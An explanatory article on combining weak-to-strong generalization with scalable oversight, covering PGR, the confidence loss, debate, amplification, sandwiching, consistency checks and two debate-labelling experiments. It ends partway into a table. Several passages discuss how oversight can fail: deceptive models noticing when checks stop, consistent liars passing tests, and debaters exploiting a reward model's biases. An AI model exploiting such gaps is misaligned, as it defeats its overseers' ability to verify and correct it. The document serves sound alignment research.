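# Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight: designs, experiments and disagreements

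## What do the separate experiments test, and what do they leave out?

Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization address the same AI safety problem, which is that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. A standard way to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater cannot tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so training on the rater's judgments rewards code that merely looks right.

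Scalable oversight methods try to improve the supervisor's judgement, usually with help from AI systems. Weak-to-strong generalization methods take the flawed judgement as given and try to train a model that performs better than its supervisor. Both are hard to test because scoring an experiment requires ground truth (answers the researchers know to be correct), and people can usually do the tasks for which they have ground truth. Each experiment therefore simulates the real case by having a weaker party stand in for the human supervisor, while the researchers hold back the correct answers for scoring.

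### A small model in place of the human

Working at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They took three steps for each task.

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model (trained it further, on this one task) with ground truth labels for half of the dataset. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labelled the other half.
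2. They finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. The student never saw the correct ones.
3. They finetuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model can do on the task.

The headline measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

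Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has recovered 15 of them, so PGR is 0.75. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 79.5% also scores 0.75, after a gain of 1.5 points.

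The student has no obvious reason to beat its supervisor, because its training rewards agreement with the weak labels, including their mistakes. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. But a large pretrained model may already represent the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the hope is that the weak labels can elicit this knowledge just by indicating the right task. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, offers a Bayesian explanation in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a strong prior in favour of the truth.

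### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task: 22 standard language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions; chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move; and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

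On the language tasks, plain finetuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the smallest supervisors, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR also rose with student size, which is encouraging if AI systems keep growing more capable relative to their supervisors. In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for a given supervisor. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped.

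Reward modelling did worst. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when their supervisors were not much smaller than they were. This result matters more than the other two because developers train reward models to align assistants. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by roughly 10–20% by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels. Adding a stopping rule that used ground truth raised it to 30–40%, but nobody supervising a superhuman system could use that rule. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train an assistant against it, so the experiment does not show whether such a reward model would remain accurate when another model tries to maximize its score. Their open questions include why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks.

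### The confidence loss

The best language results came from a change to the student's training objective. Plain finetuning penalizes the student whenever its prediction departs from the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a penalty for departing from the student's own best guess:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

f(x) is the student's probability that example x is "correct", f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the balance between the terms.

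The formula trains the student on a blended label. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Plain finetuning would pull the student's prediction down towards 0.3, but the confidence loss keeps it close to 0.9, even though this contradicts the supervisor's label.

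Two details keep the student from simply confirming its own first guesses. First, the weight α rises from zero to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate early on. Second, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounds up, because their datasets contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. This threshold gives the student information about the true labels, and it is practical only for classification with few classes. They report that it made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few.

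The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places the resulting model, which was supervised by a GPT-2-level model, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It also states that the method does not work for reward modelling on ChatGPT preference data.

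The gain from the confidence loss also depends on the student's size, and smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. When EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The basic effect therefore replicates on open models, but the most striking number in the original work comes from models far larger than those EleutherAI used.

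The student seems to outperform its supervisor largely because it has trouble copying the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and training pushed all the students towards agreement. Where the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data, as it learned the errors too. Theoretical results are consistent with this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier framework that establishes weak-to-strong gains when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes, and the error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that the student should not train on weak labels for too long.

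### Where the small-model analogy breaks

If the gains depend on errors that are hard for the student to copy, the kind of errors the supervisor makes matters a lot. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments differ from the superhuman case in this respect, and call the issue "imitation saliency". Large language models learn from so much human writing that they will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. They get no comparable training in predicting a small model's errors. A superhuman student with a human supervisor could therefore learn to output whatever the human would say. In a deliberately extreme test that included the supervisor's judgment in every prompt, average PGR fell to about zero. Human errors also follow patterns, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) objects that existing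 studies generally assume clean data, whereas supervision in practice often has systematic biases.

Their other stated disanalogy is "pretraining leakage". The GPT-4 family's training text very likely contains simple science questions much like those in the test sets, along with people's answers. The student had thus already seen examples of human-level performance, and the weak labels only had to bring it out. Nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. Such a model might acquire its knowledge through reinforcement learning or another indirect route, which may make that knowledge harder to elicit. However, a small image-recognition test without the leakage still gave a PGR of around 50%. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage are both reasons to think that the published PGRs are too optimistic.

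Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Developers supervising a superhuman system would have nothing comparable to check against. EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong generalization cannot be a complete solution, because someone must still verify that the student generalized as intended, and ordinary human supervision is not reliable enough for that. Burns and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model has no deceptive aims of its own.

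### Debate

Scalable oversight methods focus on the supervisor. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a judge, who picks a winner. For example, if the question is which holiday destination is best, one debater might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, rather than every argument about travel. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

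A theorem shows that in an idealized case, with perfect play and a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who directly checks one proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumes an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they construct protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

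In the 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels. One was honest, and the other had committed in advance to a false label. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Irving and colleagues say they gave the debaters more information as a substitute for better reasoning, since few AI systems at the time could reason better than a person. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes later results as positive where the debaters have information that the judge lacks and more mixed where they do not. Using a classifier as the judge also leaves out people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

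Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary use of an AI system, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Debate experiments often require the consultant to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

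### Amplification

Amplification builds a stronger supervisor by combining a weak one with copies of the model being trained. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model trains on the combined answers. At first it replies at random and the person does all the work, but it soon learns to copy the simplest answers. The person can then handle slightly harder questions with its help, and the process repeats.

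Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle, a question that splits naturally into two questions about half as many repetitions. The model learned nearly as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split all the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about whether people can break up messy real questions.

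### Sandwiching

Sandwiching puts real people in the weak role. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts in some respects but which experts can still judge reliably, so the model sits between the two groups. The non-experts work with the model to try to reach the answers the experts would give, and the researchers hold back the experts' answers for scoring. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies a precursor in 2019 work by Irving and Askell.

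Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered questions about a story under a time limit and could talk to an AI assistant. The instructions suggested asking it for relevant quotations (and searching the text to make sure they were real), for the best arguments on each side, and for criticism of its own earlier replies. They also advised resetting the conversation from time to time, because the assistant tended to make later replies consistent with an earlier mistake. This design is closer to human supervision than one with a small model as supervisor, because the supervisor's errors are human ones. But it works only where experts exist, so it can't cover tasks beyond every expert, which are the ones people worry about.

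### Easy-to-hard training

Weak-to-strong experiments give the student labels of mixed quality across the whole task. Easy-to-hard experiments give it correct labels on easy problems only, then test it on hard ones. The reasoning behind the easy-to-hard design is that people supervising a superhuman system will still be able to answer some questions reliably, and could train the system on those alone.

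Burns and colleagues ran early tests of training on easy examples in an appendix. They finetuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, in some cases as low as 800, and tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles well above the cutoff. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The language tasks have no difficulty ratings, so the researchers counted an example as easy if even small models got it right. Large models trained on easy examples often performed well, but they generally did better with harder training examples, so training only on easy ones can hurt performance even when every label is correct.

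"Hard" can mean different things in these tests. Puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa, and a rating based on small models' failures measures something different from either. More importantly, somebody has to know the answers to the hard problems in order to score the test. This is true even of *EnsemW2S* (2025), which trains weak models on "human-level" data and reports better generalization to "superhuman-level" data.

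The table below sets out the main differences between each setup and the supervision of a system that outperforms everyone.

| Setup | Who or what plays the weak supervisor | How it differs from the real case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | A small model | Human errors may be easier for the student to imitate than a small model's errors. Pretraining data already contains human-level answers. Researchers can tune their methods against ground truth. |
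| Debate | A judge who sees less than the debaters (in the 2018 experiment, an image classifier) | The debaters have more information than the judge, but not necessarily better reasoning. A classifier lacks the biases of a human judge. |
| Amplification | A hand-written program that splits questions (in the 2018 experiments) | Real questions may not split cleanly, and people may not be able to split them. The puzzles have answers that a program can compute. |
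| Sandwiching | Non-experts with an AI assistant | The test depends on available experts who know the right answers. |
| Easy-to-hard training | Correct labels on easy problems | The "hard" problems are ones that people have already labelled. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models can come apart. |

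## How can the methods be combined?

A developer could use scalable oversight to improve the labels a strong model is trained on, and weak-to-strong methods to improve what the model learns from them. Two sets of proposals appeared in December 2023, the same month Burns and colleagues published their experiments. Jan Leike (2023), a co-author of the Burns paper, listed eight combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), with co-authors from the AI safety group Redwood Research, described two more and argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction.

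Leike thinks either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expects to need both. He wants to align models up to about four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute, though he calls this target a rough educated guess. He estimates that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and that making use of the fact that work is easier to evaluate than to produce might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the rest. Adding these contributions together works only if they don't overlap. Burns and colleagues point out that oversight methods typically also rely on evaluation being easier, so Leike may be counting some of the same gain twice.

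The table groups the ten designs by where the two methods join.

| Where the methods join | Design | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight improves the labels | People compare responses with an AI assistant's help, and a strong reward model trains on their preferences. | Leike |
| Oversight improves the labels | A model trains under scalable oversight, then goes through weak-to-strong training. | Leike |
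| Oversight improves the labels | People compare responses after reading critiques, and a reward model learns from the confident comparisons. | Radhakrishnan |
| Oversight improves the labels | A strong student imitates a person who delegates subtasks to a weaker model, with noise added to the labels. | Radhakrishnan |
| Generalization trains the judge or an assistant | A strong reward model learns from human verdicts on debates and judges new debates. | Leike |
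| Generalization trains the judge or an assistant | A strong reward model supervises the smallest parts of a decomposed task. | Leike |
| Generalization trains the judge or an assistant | A strong model trained on human demonstrations takes part in the oversight of other work. | Leike |
| One method checks the other | A weak-to-strong reward model evaluates a model trained under scalable oversight. | Leike |
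| One method checks the other | People with an AI assistant look for faults in a model trained on a weak-to-strong reward. | Leike |
| Each covers what the other cannot | Oversight handles the tasks people can supervise, and generalization handles the rest. | Leike |

### Oversight improves the labels

In Radhakrishnan's first protocol, a rater compares two responses from a language model and can ask the model to critique both. The rater then records which response they prefer and how confident they are. A reward model trains either on only the confident comparisons, or on all of them with an auxiliary loss that encourages confident predictions.

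Suppose a user has asked for a program that removes duplicate customer records. Response A is tidy and well commented, response B is clumsy, and an unaided rater would pick A. The rater reads in the critique of A that it treats any two customers with the same name as duplicates, confirms this with a quick test, and picks B with 95% confidence. This preference for B goes into the training set, while a comparison on which the rater was only 55% sure is left out. The reward model trains on the remaining comparisons and later scores programs that nobody has compared.

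This design avoids the mismatch between a small model's errors and human errors because a person supplies the labels. But a strong student may still be very good at predicting human errors. Critiques should reduce the number of errors, but those that both the rater and the critic miss will remain, and they may follow a pattern.

The pattern of a weak supervisor's errors can matter as much as their number. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions. The student barely improved on weak supervisors built so that it could reproduce their predictions exactly, but it became substantially more accurate than its labels when the supervisors' errors were replaced with the same number of random ones. An assisted rater who makes fewer but more regular mistakes could therefore be a worse teacher than the accuracy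 of the labels suggests.

The evidence for confidence filtering is also weak. Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5–20% of examples in each class that the weak supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%. Their supervisor was a small model whose confidence tracked its accuracy well. A human rater who has just read a persuasive critique may be less well calibrated, in which case the filter would keep some wrong labels that the rater was confident about.

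Radhakrishnan's second protocol starts with amplification and trains a stronger model S to imitate Amp(H, W), a person H who delegates subtasks to copies of a language model W. Random noise in the labels is meant to make imitation harder, in the hope that S learns "something more robust" than a simulation of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues had already tried adding noise to weak labels. The students copied the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. A related test, in which they added noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, suggests why. The student averaged the noise away and finished close to the original supervisor's accuracy. The noise hid the systematic errors for a while but didn't correct them. Neither test used an amplified human, so they don't settle whether the protocol works, but any gain would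 probably have to come from the amplification.

A reader commenting on Radhakrishnan's post suggests having the student help improve the labels. If the student has two incompatible hypotheses about what the supervisor wants, it could devise test cases that distinguish between them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. For example, the student might be unsure whether raters prefer a flattering response because it is better or because the flattery misled them. This method would address systematic errors directly, but it depends on the student recognizing that it is uncertain.

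### Generalization trains the judge

Leike's debate design makes the strong student part of the oversight procedure. People judge a set of debates, and developers use these verdicts to train a strong reward model rather than to train the debaters directly. The reward model then judges new debates.

Debate can be combined with weak-to-strong generalization by training a reward model on thousands of debate transcripts and their human verdicts, most of which are correct. Suppose one debater argues that a program is safe to run, and the other points to a line that accepts input of any length. The human judge wrongly sides with the first debater, whose explanation is smoother. If weak-to-strong generalization works, the reward model learns to favour the debater with the correct answer despite such mistakes in its training data, and would pick the second debater here. The reward model's verdicts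 on later debates are then used to reward the debaters.

The verdicts include the human biases that were missing from the 2018 experiment with an image classifier as judge, and people no longer have to judge every debate. But the reward model may also learn to prefer smooth explanations, and debaters trained against it will then learn to exploit that preference. Many of Leike's designs depend on a reward model that withstands this kind of optimization, which his team had not yet studied. A 2025 LessWrong post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that the poor 2023 results on reward modelling limit the method's usefulness in any scheme built on reward models. Its author contacted one of the Burns researchers, who had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

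Using a strong judge also gives up part of debate's original appeal, which is that people can trust the judge even though it is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a weak judge model that stays fixed during training, and relies on the debate to make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Leike's judge might follow arguments that a weak judge cannot, but developers would first need a reason to believe that it had generalized correctly.

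His decomposition design relies less on generalization. It splits a task into smaller and smaller parts, and the strong reward model supervises only the parts that can't be split further. People can probably judge many of these parts fairly well, so the reward model has less human error to overcome. The design still depends on real tasks being cleanly divisible, which the early amplification experiments did not test.

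### One method checks the other

The validation designs keep one method out of training and use it to look for mistakes. In one version, developers train their best model with scalable oversight. They separately train a reward model on ordinary human labels with the best available weak-to-strong technique, then use this reward model to evaluate the first model.

Suppose the main model's answer is that two drugs are safe to take together, and AI-assisted raters approved similar answers during its training. The weak-to-strong reward model gives the answer a low score. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, but it gives the developers a reason to pay a pharmacologist to check this answer.

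Developers can count disagreements on questions whose answers nobody knows, so the check depends less on ground truth than the published experiments do. However, both models learned from people and may share a pretrained base, so they can make the same mistakes, which produce no disagreement. Burns and colleagues warn that alignment plans that look different often depend on heavily correlated assumptions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses whether alignment techniques in general are independent safety mechanisms or share failures.

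In Leike's reverse version, the developers train the main model on a weak-to-strong reward, then have people use an AI assistant to look for problems in the model's behaviour. The assistant is the same model, so if it has a blind spot about some kind of error, it will probably miss that error when it assists as well.

Leike extends the idea of checking to a whole collection of consistency tests, which he describes as a way of "dismantling the web of lies". Some compare a model's answer with other things it produces:

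- Its answer to a whole task should match the result of doing the parts separately and recombining them.
- Its answer should fit its own explanations and critiques.
- It should give compatible answers to the same question asked in different ways, especially when it can't carry information from one version to the next.
- Its probabilities should obey the usual rules. A model that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and its negation 50% has made a mistake somewhere.

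Other checks compare the model's answer with outside evidence, such as the answer of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels, or what researchers know about the model's internal workings. Another check tests whether the model's behaviour fits its own reading of the written principles it is supposed to follow.

Leike argues that each added test makes lying harder, because a liar has to keep more statements consistent. With enough tests, lying successfully would take more capability than the best models have. A model that passed them all would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". This leaves out a model that is consistently mistaken. A model that reports what well-informed people believe could pass many of the tests while repeating errors those people share.

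How much each new test adds also depends on whether it misses the same lies as the other tests. If five tests each miss half of a model's lies, and their misses are independent, only about 3% of the lies get past all five. If they all miss the same half, 50% get through, the same as with one test.

Evidence on consistency as a training objective is mixed. Burns and colleagues had students rephrase each question and penalized them for answering the two versions differently, but this brought no improvement on the language tasks they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in a research agenda titled *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, describes later work by Wen and colleagues (2025) that came much closer to matching ordinary supervised training. Their method looks for labels that predict one another well and contain few contradictions. AISI cautions that such results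 concern short problems with obvious variants to compare. Nobody knows whether consistency across a fixed number of related questions ensures consistency overall. Training a model to pass a test also makes a pass weaker evidence that its answers are true.

### Each method covers what the other cannot

The remaining design divides the tasks between the two methods. Developers use scalable oversight wherever people can supervise the model's behaviour, splitting the work recursively if necessary. They rely on generalization where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it, where supervision data is very scarce, or where deployment situations differ from those in training.

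Suppose a model must find a bug in a program and also choose the most promising of ten research projects. A rater can reliably label the model's answer about the bug by reading a critique and running the program. The choice of project gets no label, because the evidence that would settle it is years away. The developers train the model on the first task and hope that its tendency to answer correctly carries over to the second.

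This division avoids the assumption that people can judge every task with enough help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that most oversight methods have AI systems explain or argue for what they do, but a system may have good reasons for an action that no short explanation captures. But the design keeps the hardest problem of easy-to-hard training, which is that developers cannot tell whether generalization worked on the tasks left to it. Leike himself dislikes this "leap of faith", partly because a deceptive model could recognize when people stop checking.

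Radhakrishnan suggests training models on difficult fields where human supervision is strong, in the hope that the training transfers to a field of similar difficulty where it is weaker. Tasks that people can evaluate are not always easier than tasks they cannot. For instance, designing secure cryptography may be about as hard as AI safety research, and people may be better at evaluating it only because they have worked on it for longer. Radhakrishnan expects transfer between equally difficult fields to be easier than transfer from easy problems to hard ones, but he presents this as an intuition and says that very capable systems will eventually require both kinds of transfer.

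### Why researchers studied them separately

Early experiments kept weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight apart, and Radhakrishnan gave a practical reason. Weak-to-strong experiments are most informative when the supervisor is far less capable than the student. Oversight experiments need a supervisor that can at least follow basic instructions, and in 2023 even the best models were barely capable enough for oversight techniques to work. A GPT-2-level supervisor was far less capable than GPT-4 but could not judge a debate or use a critique, and any model that could was too close in capability to the best student available.

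By 2026 this is much less of an obstacle. The best models are much more capable than GPT-4, while following a simple debate takes about as much ability as before, so the gap between a usable supervisor and a strong student can be wider. Researchers have started to use this wider gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trains a strong model on a weaker model's verdicts, and in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) weak judges use debates to label rewards. A GPT-2-level supervisor is still too weak to follow a debate, so an experiment that matches the widest gaps in the Burns paper has to use a stronger student.

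The capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees still causes problems. AISI notes that oversight techniques often need very large models to show any measurable effect, and that researchers have struggled to get positive results from more than two turns of interaction, even with frontier models. It asks for test settings with small student models so that more groups can run experiments. A 2025 scaling study of four oversight games, summarized in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Researchers can now build a wide gap into an oversight experiment, but the oversight may stop working before the gap is as wide as they want.

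Radhakrishnan also called for shared baselines, so that researchers who propose an oversight technique compare it with a weak-to-strong technique and a hybrid, and vice versa. For models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, he suggests a sandwiching test in which researchers may use any method to get the best performance. He proposes a separate, adversarial test for models that might be scheming. When a weaker language model stands in for the human, the sandwiching test has essentially the same rules as the Burns experiments, and Burns and colleagues say that their setup can compare oversight methods with generalization methods. Without such a comparison, a debate technique that raises PGR from 0.3 to 0.5 might look worthwhile even if the confidence loss reaches 0.6 on the same task and takes far fewer resources.

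### Is weak-to-strong generalization a method or a test setup?

It seems strange to list weak-to-strong generalization as an alternative to oversight methods if its setup can test them. Burns and colleagues contributed to the confusion by using the term in two ways. They introduced their experiment as an analogy for human supervision and used "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean students outperforming their supervisors, but their appendix on alignment plans lists "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF and scalable oversight.

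Later authors use the term in all of these ways. *AI Alignment*, a survey first released in 2023, calls it a phenomenon and a valuable analogy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists it as one of many scalable oversight protocols, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also places it under scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) uses the setup as a proxy for scalable oversight, and has AI agents try to raise the PGR score. AISI includes weak-to-strong supervision among the oversight proposals it wants tested and elsewhere describes it as a problem that Burns and colleagues identified.

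The objection to calling weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) a method matters because ordinary RLHF already trains a capable model on imperfect human labels. If a combined design adds only the hope that the model will generalize well, "debate plus weak-to-strong generalization" is just debate followed by normal training. Several of Leike's designs are open to this criticism because they rely on "our best W2SG technique" without specifying it.

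The best reply is to point to specific changes in training. Google DeepMind's paper describes weak-to-strong generalization as accepting a flawed training signal and changing the model's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others), for example through the architecture, training objective or optimizer. The confidence loss is one such change, because removing it changes what the student learns from the same labels. Another is training a reward model on the text of conversations before training it on preferences.

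Another objection is that there seems to be no reason to use a weak model's labels when a stronger model is available. The weak model is only a stand-in for humans, and Leike says the eventual aim is to use human supervision. Burns and colleagues add, though, that supervising today's models with weaker ones would be convenient if it worked.

The 2025 LessWrong post accepts that there is a method but says one could reasonably call it a hack, because a strong enough student with enough data should learn to copy its supervisor's errors. It compares the method to amplification without the amplification step. To fix this, it proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence, whereas an ordinary Bayesian update would treat the label as certain. For example, a label might double the odds of a claim from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%. If every label kept the same weight,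 a large enough dataset would still lead the student to imitate its supervisor, so the proposal also caps the labels' total influence. The post offers no experiment and says the fix gives no extra reason to expect superhuman performance.

It is clearest to describe the Burns experiment as a setup, the student's advantage over its supervisor as a result, and changes like the confidence loss as methods. In these terms, a debate experiment scored by PGR uses the weak-to-strong setup, but it tests a combination of methods only if it also changes how the student learns from the labels.

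## Does debate give a weak supervisor better training labels?

In weak-to-strong training, debate can be used to help the weak supervisor label answers. Two copies of the strong model argue about each answer, the weak supervisor labels it after reading the arguments, and the strong model trains on the labels as usual. Two teams tested this and got different results. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, found that debate made the labels slightly worse. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that training with debate produced better strong models on all four of their datasets.

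### A judge with no practice

Sang and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, in yes-or-no form, where the model sees a question and a proposed answer and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. Their supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, which they prompted for a "Yes" or "No" without training it on SciQ. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Copies of the same 7B model, without further training, assisted the supervisor.

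For one kind of assistance, background knowledge, the assistant read the question but not the proposed answer and wrote the supervisor a short note of relevant facts. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%.

For debate, one copy of the 7B model explained why the proposed answer was correct and another explained why it was incorrect. In two further rounds, each revised its explanation after reading the other's. The supervisor saw only the latest pair of explanations. Its accuracy was 67.6% without debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. After three rounds, the student reached 82.2%, against a baseline of 82.6%. Debate didn't help here, but with a test set of about 2,000 examples, the small drops after three rounds could easily be chance and are not good evidence that it did harm.

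In one of their failure cases, the supervisor judges whether "hydrogen" correctly answers a question about what organic chemistry studies. Without a debate, it correctly rejects the answer. In the debate, one side argues that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, the other points out that organic compounds contain carbon, and the supervisor accepts the answer.

Sang and colleagues blame the debate prompt, which may be too long for a 1.8B model, and the base models' limited ability to follow debate instructions. They also suggest that debate suits subjective questions better than factual ones. This explanation is less convincing, since Lang and colleagues report a gain on SciQ, a dataset of factual science questions.

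A background note about the question can contain the right answer, in which case the supervisor only has to check whether the proposed answer matches. This works well as long as the strong model writing the note is honest. If it isn't, there is no opponent to object, and a false note can lead to wrong labels.

### Judges trained on debates

Lang and colleagues used a 7B Qwen model as the supervisor and a 14B Qwen model as both debater and student. Besides SciQ, they tested on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and AnthropicHH (human preferences between assistant responses).

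1. Two copies of the 14B model debated each example for three turns. The first argued for its assigned answer, the second argued for the opposite answer and listed flaws in the first argument, and the first then replied.
2. The researchers finetuned the 7B model on ground truth for half of the data, with the debate transcript attached to each example. They did this four times, generating a fresh set of debates each time, to get an ensemble of four weak models.
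3. The ensemble labelled the other half of the data. The researchers averaged the four models' probabilities and finetuned the 14B student on the averages.

The resulting students recovered 56.5% to 76.5% of the performance gap, compared with 30.4% to 51.3% for students trained on labels from an ordinary 7B supervisor.

The two experiments differ in so many ways that they don't really contradict each other.

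| | Sang and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Qwen 1.8B chat model, prompted | Qwen 7B, finetuned on ground truth |
| Debaters and student | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
| What the supervisor reads | Each side's latest explanation | The full transcript |
| Label | One judge's "Yes" or "No" | Average of four models' probabilities |
| Supervisor's SciQ accuracy without help | 67.6% | 90.0% |
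| Student's SciQ accuracy without debate | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| Student's SciQ accuracy with debate | 82.2% | 92.6% |

Training the judge is probably the most important difference. Lang's weak models were trained on up to 10,000 debates per dataset, labelled with the correct answers. From this training, a model can learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany correct answers. It can also learn to ignore the transcript when it doesn't help, so a misleading debate is less likely to make it less accurate than it would be without the debate. Sang's supervisor judged debates without any such training.

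Human judges could practise judging debates only on questions that somebody can answer. Lang's experiment does not test whether skill at judging carries over to questions nobody can answer, because the practice debates and the debates used for labelling come from the same datasets.

The teams also got different results from longer debates. Extra rounds helped Sang's supervisor recover some of its lost accuracy, while Lang's students got worse when debates ran past three turns. This may be because Sang's debaters rewrote their explanations each round, so the supervisor had about the same amount to read, while Lang's transcripts grew with every turn. Lang and colleagues say their 14B debaters also struggled to process long transcripts and follow instructions as debates went on.

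### How large is Lang's gain?

The published PGRs follow from the accuracies, but they make the improvement look bigger than it is because the supervisor and the ceiling model are only 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points apart in accuracy.

| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Student, plain labels | Student, debate ensemble | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain labels | PGR, debate ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
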